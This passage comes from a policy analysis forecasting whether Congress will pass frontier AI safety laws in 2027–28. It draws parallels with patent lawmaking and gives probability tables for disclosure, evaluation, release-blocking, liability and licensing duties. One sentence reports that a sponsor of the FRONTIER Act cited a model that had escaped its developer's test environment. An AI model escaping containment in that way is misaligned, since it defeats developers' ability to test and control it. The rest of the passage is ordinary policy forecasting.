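A coalition satisfied with patent law could wait, as technology companies did after 2017. Waiting is worse for AI developers because each new state law adds to their duties. They therefore have a reason to accept federal duties in return for a limit on what states can require.

How much developers would gain from a federal ceiling depends on what the states enact. If twenty states copied SB 53, a developer could write one safety framework and send nearly the same incident report to twenty offices, which would be only a nuisance. If ten of them instead copied the Illinois law and each required an audit under its own rules, the developer might have to pay for ten audits. Laws like the Illinois one therefore make a federal ceiling much more valuable to developers than further copies of SB 53 would.

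#### Courts can settle less

*Patent Law's Short-Lived Era of Normalcy* (2026), a law review essay, describes how judges rewrote the rules on injunctions, damages and legal fees while Congress was deadlocked, and calls the years from 2018 to 2024 unusually calm. From 2012 to 2024, Patent Office judges found patents invalid 42 percent of the time, almost the same rate as courts. The calm removed much of the pressure for a new statute. The essay says Congress has not modified patent law since 2011, which is true of every rule the industries fight over.

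Judges could do this because the patent statute already gave them broad terms to interpret, such as "exceptional" cases. No federal statute gives judges similar terms on frontier AI. They can decide whether a state law is constitutional and award damages to someone a model has hurt. If juries began to treat a lack of testing as negligence, developers would test more, but that would take years and could start only after someone was injured. A court cannot license evaluators or tell developers to file incident reports with a federal agency.

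Executive action may make AI legislation seem less urgent, as court rulings did for patent legislation. In 2025 the Patent Office gave patent owners much of what the PREVAIL Act would give them, without a vote in Congress, and the 2026 accord between the White House and the developers could have a similar effect. A new director or president can easily undo either policy.

#### There are few companies, and they are close together

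About 300 organisations lobbied on the America Invents Act, whereas the heaviest duties in the FRONTIER Act would apply to perhaps a handful of companies. With so few, a single defection changes the industry's overall position. When Eli Lilly disagreed with a technology firm over patents, each still had dozens of companies on its side. Anthropic's public opposition to the moratorium mattered more because it is one of the few leading AI developers.

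Geography matters too. Richman found that senators from states with more patents per person voted for stronger patents, and also looked at how evenly patents were spread across states. In 1973–74 the average state had one more patent per 10,000 people than the median state. By 1983–84 that gap had halved. Congress passed its main laws strengthening patents while the gap was narrow, and stopped soon after it began to widen in the 1990s. Richman's explanation is that when patents are spread widely, more senators have constituents who profit from them.

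Most leading AI developers have their headquarters in California, so on Richman's logic few senators have a local developer to protect. That fits the 99 to 1 vote, but only loosely, because his explanation rests on a single fall and rise in the gap over thirty years, when many other things also changed. The AI industry also reaches well beyond its headquarters, so a senator whose state has large data centres may care about developers based elsewhere.

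#### Incidents

We can't predict from the patent record how Congress would respond to an AI disaster, because patents never caused a disaster. The closest equivalent was the 2006 threat to shut down BlackBerry's service. Technology firms could cite it as an example, but the company settled and Congress passed nothing. A serious AI incident could injure people and could happen at any time. When six House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, one of them pointed to a model that had escaped its developer's test environment days before.

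### Scholars who doubt that interest groups explain patent law

Sachs's *The New Model of Interest Group Representation in Patent Law* (*Yale Journal of Law & Technology*) disputes an assumption behind the first four rules, that organised groups largely decide what happens to a bill. Most scholars of intellectual property, she writes, explain its statutes as bargains among interest groups. She tests that explanation on the 1982 act that created the Federal Circuit, the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 and the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984. She concludes that patent laws lie along a spectrum, and that Congress has often passed them when the groups they affected were unorganised or did not yet exist. Copyright statutes fit the usual explanation much more closely. She proposes a set of factors to explain the difference that others can test on new laws.

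Other writers find that interest groups helped bring about two of the same statutes. Mercatus Center's *The True Story of How the Patent Bar Captured a Court* says that Congress created the Federal Circuit at the urging of patent lawyers, who had wanted a specialised court for decades. *Universities* notes that universities helped get the Bayh-Dole Act through Congress. These facts weaken Sachs's argument less than they seem to, because patent lawyers were a profession, and the industries that now fight over patents were not yet organised against each other. Universities rarely patented anything before 1980, so most of their present interest in patents came from the Act.

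Richman calls the evidence that special interests captured patent policy "generally very thin" and complains that scholars often assert capture without citing any. But he rejects the idea that Congress acted only in the public interest. In the late 1980s it extended several drug patents after they had been granted. This benefited the owners but could not encourage inventions that already existed.

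Craig Nard and Andrew Morriss are among the defenders of the interest-group account. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Does Public Choice Explain Patent Law?*, they use it to explain patent law from 1790 to 1870, when courts made most of the rules. *The Political Economy of Intellectual Property Reforms* (Kesan and Gallo, 2019) links the chances of reform to each group's economic and lobbying power.

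Lobbying power is a weak guide to how the recent patent bills have fared. R Street Institute's *The U.S. Supreme Court vs. the U.S. Congress* argues that the groups behind the 2011 law drifted apart once they had what they wanted, leaving patent owners as the most vocal group. It explains bills such as PERA and PREVAIL by pointing to the more than $382 million that the drug and health products industry spent on lobbying, on all subjects, in 2023. Yet neither bill has reached the floor. The money may help to explain why senators introduce such bills and keep holding hearings on them, but not why the bills fail, unless one also counts the technology companies and patients' groups that oppose them.

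Sachs's findings probably apply better to AI in 2023 than in 2026. When Hawley and Blumenthal published their licensing outline in 2023, few groups lobbied on frontier safety. By 2026 the developers' allies had a super PAC with more than $100 million in pledges, and safety advocates had money from Anthropic. Congress can no longer write the first frontier statute before the interested groups organise.

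Her work also suggests that a statute could create its own interest group. Bayh-Dole gave universities patent rights, and 35 years later 144 universities wrote to Congress to defend the value of their patents. A federal law that made developers hire licensed evaluators would create firms that depend on the requirement for revenue. Those firms would have a strong reason to oppose its repeal and any change that made evaluations cheaper or unnecessary.

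## Which industry alignments are likely to help or block AI safety statutes

The 120th Congress will sit from January 3, 2027 to January 3, 2029, with Democrats controlling both chambers and Donald Trump as president. It has about a 40 percent chance of enacting a frontier AI safety statute, most likely a disclosure law like California's. Percentages not attributed to a forecaster are inferences from the patent and AI records, and a reader who weighs the same evidence differently could reasonably move most of them by ten points.

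### Base rates

One of the eleven Congresses since 2005 has passed a comprehensive patent law, a rate of 9 percent, but that figure rests on a single event. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for short records, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives (1 + 1) / (11 + 2), or about 15 percent per Congress.

The answer depends a good deal on what counts as success. The table assumes that the current Congress ends without a frontier AI law.

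| What counts as a success | Record | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A comprehensive patent law | 1 of 11 Congresses | 2/13 = 15% |
| The same, plus the CREATES Act and the 2022 cut in patent fees | 3 of 11 Congresses | 4/13 = 31% |
| A federal frontier AI statute since 2023 | 0 of 2 Congresses | 1/4 = 25% |
| A state frontier AI law, among bills that reached a governor | 3 of 4 bills | 4/6 = 67% |
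| A state frontier AI law, among all the states | 3 of 50 states | 4/52 = 8% |

The 31 percent for narrow laws is close to the rate Baumgartner and colleagues found for lobbying issues in general, with policy changing on 30 of 98 issues after two years. The 25 percent for federal AI law means very little, because it gives two imaginary results as much weight as the two real ones.

State laws give the widest spread, from 8 to 67 percent. The 67 percent leaves out every bill that died before reaching a governor, and the 8 percent includes states where nobody pressed for a law. California, New York and Illinois also had Democratic governors and legislatures, whereas a federal bill will face a Republican president and need 60 votes in the Senate.

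A disclosure law would be narrower than the America Invents Act but more contested than a fee cut, so about 25 percent is a fair starting estimate.

### From 25 to 40 percent

The election is the main reason to go higher. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) estimated the morning after the vote that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. Two weeks later, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) still gave 56 as the upper figure. With 56 seats, Democrats would need four Republican votes to end debate on a bill.

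Four Republican senators have written or negotiated bills on frontier models. Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to test advanced systems. John Kennedy has a bill requiring a "kill switch" that companies would control. John Thune and Ted Cruz spent part of 2026 negotiating a duty of care with Amy Klobuchar. But Thune and Cruz wanted to override state AI laws in return, and many Democrats no longer see a reason to agree to that.

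The president is the larger obstacle. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that Trump had called concern about AI a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Even with 56 senators and 261 representatives voting together, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto.

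Suppose the House has an 85 percent chance of passing a disclosure bill. If it does, the Senate has a 70 percent chance of finding 60 votes for a text both chambers accept. If that happens, there is a 65 percent chance that Trump signs the bill, perhaps as part of a defence or spending law, or that Congress overrides his veto. Together, these estimates give the bill a 39 percent chance of becoming law. The 65 percent estimate is the least certain. The overall chance would be 24 percent if that estimate were 40 percent, and 54 percent if it were 90 percent.

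### The forecast for each duty

One statute could contain several of these duties, so the ranges overlap and do not add up to 100.

| Duty | Who gains | Who pays | Who can stop it | Chance of enactment by January 3, 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks and incident reports | Federal officials, the public, labs that already publish | Large developers, lightly | The president; 41 senators | 30–50% |
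| Independent evaluation | Evaluation firms, safety groups, labs with good testing records | Large developers, in fees and exposure of trade secrets | The same, with help from trade associations | 18–32% |
| Power to block a release | Anyone a dangerous model could harm | Developers, and customers that rely on a suspended model | The same, plus Democrats wary of Trump's appointees | 10–20% |
| New federal liability | Victims and trial lawyers | Developers and their insurers | The same, with nearly all of industry behind them | 4–10% |
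| Licensing or a ban | Groups that want development slowed | All leading developers and their investors | The same, plus moderate Democrats | 2–6% |

#### Published frameworks and incident reports

Large developers already publish frameworks and report incidents under state law, so a federal duty to do the same would cost them little, and few companies would spend much to defeat it. But developers or their opponents could refuse to let it pass without concessions on another issue, as technology companies did with first-inventor-to-file in 2008. A duty to publish frameworks could stall in the same way over preemption.

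#### Independent evaluation

If Congress passes a disclosure law, there is perhaps a 65 percent chance that it will require outside checks, which puts the overall chance of Congress requiring them at about 25 percent. Several senators who will shape the chamber's agenda want them. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for majority leader, has promised legislation that requires independent evaluation of leading AI companies (Giella 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked both candidates for a "day-one plan" that supports third-party evaluation. Maria Cantwell, in line to lead the Commerce Committee, also wants independent testing.

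The White House accord of September 29 could help or hurt the passage of AI safety statutes. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that it provides for internal and external reviews. A law could make those reviews binding, but the administration can also cite the accord as a reason no law is needed. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised cooperating with AI companies over regulating them at the announcement.

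A weak version is more likely than a strong one. Developers would accept Illinois-style audits more easily than evaluators who judge the framework itself.

#### Power to block a release

This power has more Republican support than its severity suggests. Stan described it as part of the terms Thune and Cruz were negotiating. Roll Call reports that Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran have a House bill that would require a kill switch in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

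Anthropic's leaked draft would also let the federal government block a frontier model, but only above a high threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic pitches Congress on when Washington could block a frontier AI model* (2026) puts the threshold at more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and says this would make action before any harm nearly impossible. The article overstates the effect of these numbers, since the June House draft used almost the same ones to define a catastrophic risk. The requirement in Anthropic's draft to convince a court first would probably delay officials more than the threshold would.

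Democrats have their own reason for caution, because until January 2029 a Trump appointee would have the power to suspend a model and might use it against a company the president disliked. They could delay the power until the next administration or, as Anthropic proposed, require a judge's approval.

Kennedy's company-run kill switch would be much easier to pass, but it would not let the government block anything.

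#### Liability

Van Hollen's plan would hold developers liable for the risks they create, and Hashim thinks strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was careful, may now be open for discussion. Trial lawyers would gain, but passing a liability bill takes 60 senators, while the majority leader alone could block the bill they helped stop in 2014.

They can also wait, because people harmed by a model can already sue under state law. Their more urgent concern will be a clause protecting developers from such suits, which companies may request in exchange for accepting audits. If Congress legislates on liability, it is at least as likely to partially shield developers as to create a new right to sue.

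#### Licensing or a ban

Hickenlooper asked the next leader to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human direction. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development. Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, also quotes Scott Peters, a moderate California Democrat, who called the AI discussion "pretty populist, pretty devoid of fact". A ban would need votes from nearly every Democrat and at least four Republican senators. Its drafters would also have to distinguish forbidden self-improvement from engineers' use of AI to write code.

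Licensing is a little more plausible. Hashim expects a bill with "mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models", which would amount to licensing the top few. But Sam Altman asked for licensing in 2023, when there was hardly any organised opposition, and Congress never voted on it.

### Four alignments

Three of the alignments are mutually exclusive, and the table treats them as the only possibilities. The fourth, in which companies that use AI take a side, could occur alongside any of the three.

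| Alignment | Chance that it describes most of 2027–28 | Chance of a disclosure law or more, if it does | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading labs united behind a federal ceiling | 30% | 45% | 13.5% |
| Labs split, with investors and open-model developers opposed | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Labs and safety groups agreed on a federal floor | 20% | 60% | 12% |

The products add up to about 40 percent, close to the 39 percent from counting votes. This is weak confirmation, because both figures depend on the same judgements.

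#### Labs united behind a ceiling

Trump would sign this bill most readily, since he called for a law that overrides state rules in his December 2025 order. The labs would have money and a simple argument about conflicting state laws, but they had much the same advantages in 2025 and still failed to get the moratorium passed.

Industry unity would help only if the ceiling on state law came with strong duties and covered little. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the Great American AI Act and its broad ceiling within hours, even though the bill would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. By September, Lori Trahan had narrowed the ceiling, and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, was citing her work as an example of what his party was doing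 on AI.

#### Labs split, investors and open-model developers opposed

This was the line-up on SB 1047, and it remains the default, because the interests that divided the companies then have not changed.

A split weakens the industry but doesn't guarantee a law, as Newsom's veto showed. The president could likewise veto a federal bill, and investors would have a good chance of persuading him to. A bill is most likely to pass if, like SB 53, it leaves open models alone and requires little beyond disclosure.

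Investors will lose some of their power over members of Congress who fear their campaign spending. Leading the Future, the super PAC funded partly by Andreessen Horowitz, lost in South Carolina, which Hashim says was its only competitive race. One race is weak evidence, but members tend to notice such losses.

#### Labs and safety groups agreed on a floor

A federal floor would not relieve labs of state law, so they need another reason to support one. They may want to help write the federal rules while Trump is still president instead of leaving them to a Democratic successor. A floor would also bind rivals that have spent less on safety. In Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei promises to advocate strong guardrails at both the state and federal levels. That position fits a floor better than the company's leaked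 draft did.

If such an agreement formed, Congress would probably pass the bill, and the remaining doubt would be whether Trump would sign it. The patent parallel is the America Invents Act, but that bargain gave each side something it wanted, whereas here the labs would give up a ceiling and get much less in return.

#### Companies that use AI

Hotels and shops joined the patent fight when they began receiving demand letters. The cost of attacks carried out with AI may similarly draw banks, hospitals and retailers into the fight over AI safety statutes. Van Hollen cited recent cyber disruptions in his plan. A bank that has paid to recover from an attack has reason to want models tested for hacking ability before release, and its lobbyists know members of both parties.

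The same bank would oppose an emergency power to suspend a model it relied on, and its insurer would probably oppose strict liability. Companies that use AI are therefore likely to help evaluation requirements pass and to make stronger duties harder to pass. The effect should be modest, perhaps five points either way. Retailers and restaurants helped the Innovation Act pass the House in 2013 but could not get it through the Senate.

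### Who could play the universities' part

State attorneys general are the group most likely to stop a bill that many members of Congress want to support. Like universities in 2014, they have a presence in every state, allies in both parties and their own interest to protect, which is their power to enforce state law. Forty of them opposed the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. Their lawyers can also tell a senator which existing cases a preemption clause would end, much as universities could explain how joinder would affect a licence.

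Their objection would be fatal mainly to a bill with a broad ceiling. A ceiling limited to catastrophic risk would override frontier laws in only three states, and the other attorneys general might settle for access to federal incident reports. Sponsors of the PATENT Act answered most of the universities' complaints in a similar way. Children's safety groups might also be able to block a bill. They would have more influence than the attorneys general if a clause on "developing" models seemed to cover chatbots, because a senator can more easily defend a vote for children than one for a state's litigation powers.

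Attorneys general are also becoming less evenly divided by party. Democrats flipped several of the posts in November, including Texas, where Nathan Johnson won. A letter signed mostly by Democrats would be less persuasive to the Republican senators a bill needs.

A floor bill has no obvious opponent of this kind. The closest are university researchers who depend on open models, and they stayed divided over SB 1047.

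### Published forecasts and market odds

Hashim's forecast is the most optimistic. He suspects that a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with tough standards and narrower preemption, will pass in the first few months of 2027, and that Trump might sign it. His account of the votes is sound, but the timetable looks too fast. The America Invents Act had the president's support and passed the Senate 95 to 5, yet it took from January to September of 2011 to become law. The new Senate also has to choose a leader and settle which committees handle AI.

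He relies partly on Trump removing the advisers who led him to defeat, which is a guess about Trump's mood. He also relies on AI companies softening their opposition because they expect a Democratic president in 2029, and this is already happening to some extent.

Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises the technology journalist Casey Newton's warning about the precedent of social media. Congress debated social media for years after 2016 but passed no meaningful regulation, leaving judges and juries to do most of the regulating. The comparison with AI is a good one because social media companies were also unpopular with both parties. However, Congress had few detailed social media bills with duties that the companies had proposed, and it has several such bills on AI.

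Thomas Massie, an outgoing Kentucky Republican, is more pessimistic than Newton. He thinks technology executives write their own rules and fund the politicians who pass them, so Congress will never "bite the hand that feeds it". But the industry failed to win its moratorium, which contradicts his view.

Numerical forecasts are older and cover somewhat different events:

| Source | Event | Odds |
|---|---|---|
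| Metaculus, a forecasting site, September 2025 | A federal law, regulation or executive order requires safety checks for AI models before January 20, 2029 | 35% |
| Polymarket, a betting market, about the end of May 2026 | An AI safety bill becomes federal law by December 31, 2026 | 13% |

The first figure comes from the Metaculus page *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025). The question's deadline is 17 days after the 120th Congress ends, so the period matches well. But an executive order would also count, which is easier than passing a statute, and forecasters gave the number more than a year before Democrats won Congress. The matching figure in the duty table for a statute that requires safety checks is 18 to 32 percent.

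Value The Markets' *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027* (2026) reported the 13 percent odds, which covered about seven months. If the monthly chance stayed constant, the odds over two years would be 1 − 0.87^(24/7), or about 38 percent. That is again close to 40, but the market is weak evidence. Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027* shows only 597 traders and under $100,000 in total bets. The question's terms also accept a law that merely restricts certain uses of AI, so one on customer-service chatbots could count.

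The *State of AI* report predicted that Trump would issue an order against state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America* marks the first prediction as correct and the second as still open. The Justice Department's task force has existed since January 2026. If it persuaded a court to strike down SB 53, developers would get part of the ceiling they want on state rules without Congress, much as patent defendants got venue limits through *TC Heartland*, and would have less reason to bargain.

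### What could make the forecast wrong

#### A major incident

Congress can move fast after a disaster, though the patent record is no guide to this. It passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a strict law on company accounts, within eight months of Enron's bankruptcy in December 2001. If an AI incident killed people or cost more than $1 billion, the chance that Congress creates a power to block AI releases might rise to 40 percent.

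The estimate for that power already includes some of this. If such an incident has a one in five chance of happening by 2029, and the power has a 40 percent chance of passing with one and an 8 percent chance without one, the total is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 8, or about 14 percent. If the chance of an incident is 50 percent, the total is 24 percent.

An incident would not necessarily lead to a statute, however. Trump could respond with an order and say he already has the powers he needs, as he did in September.

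#### The president

A firm veto threat would cut the chance of a disclosure law to perhaps 15 percent, because few Republicans would back a bill they expected to fail. Public support from Trump would raise the chance to about 65 percent and make a ceiling more likely. *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) treats the veto as the main limit on what the new majority can do.

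Trump could change his mind, because he has already endorsed external reviews through the accord. Thom Tillis, a Republican who rejected the word "hoax", suggested in September that Congress could write some of the industry's own rules into law. Trump could present such a bill as his accord with penalties added.

#### Labs that ask for limits

The forecast assumes that companies resist duties in proportion to their cost. If several leading labs together asked Congress for binding limits on development, the estimate for licensing or a ban should rise to 15 percent or more. Amodei has moved partway toward this position, saying he would accept a verifiable global pause that included China, though he thinks one is unlikely. In the meantime, he wants strong regulation in democracies.

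An AI lab's request for regulation is weak evidence that it will support actual legislation. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 a year after Sam Altman asked for licensing. Stronger evidence would be a lab endorsing a specific bill that requires something the lab does not already do.

#### Public opinion

Public concern might also raise the estimates faster than the patent record suggests. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Newsweek reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. But Hashim, who wants strong legislation, concluded that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

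The polls are weak evidence of what voters think about frontier models in particular. Many of those voters were angry about electricity bills and data centres, and Congress could respond with a law on data centres that places no requirements on the labs. Drug prices have been just as unpopular for longer, and most of the bills on them have not passed.

### Signs to watch

The changes below are in percentage points, and each applies to the estimates as they stood in December 2026.

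| Date | Sign | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| By January 3, 2027 | The outgoing Congress attaches a ceiling on state AI laws to a year-end bill | Frameworks down 10, since labs would have what they want |
| January 2027 | Senate Democrats choose Van Hollen over Schumer, or Schumer adopts the same plan | Evaluation up 3 to 5 |
| By March 31, 2027 | The Senate Commerce Committee approves a frontier bill with at least three Republican votes | Frameworks up 10, evaluation up 5 |
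| By March 31, 2027 | Committees are still arguing over who handles AI | Frameworks down 5 |
| By June 30, 2027 | Two more states pass yearly audits like those in Illinois | Evaluation up 5; a united campaign for a ceiling becomes more likely |
| By the August 2027 recess | The Senate passes a bill with 60 or more votes | Frameworks to 60 percent or higher |
| By the August 2027 recess | Neither chamber has passed a bill | Frameworks to 30 percent |
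| December 2027 | The annual defence bill leaves out frontier AI | Frameworks to 20 percent, everything else halved |
| First half of 2028 | Illinois's first audits show that outside firms can do the work | Evaluation up 5 if Congress is still considering a bill |
| November 2028 to January 3, 2029 | Congress has a bill ready for the session after the presidential election | The last real chance; without one, every estimate falls below 5 percent |

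Two proposals for new committees could change the early dates. Hickenlooper wants a Senate select committee on AI. Van Hollen and Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan want a joint committee of both chambers, which Slotkin would model on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946. A new committee that can write bills could end the rivalry between existing committees, but if it can only hold hearings, members may use it as a reason to wait.

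The number of Republican sponsors on a bill will be more informative than the number of bills. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of bills in September, and a new House caucus on AI safety, founded by two Democrats and a Republican, will probably produce more. Four Republican senators backing the same text, with its preemption clause settled, would justify raising the estimate.
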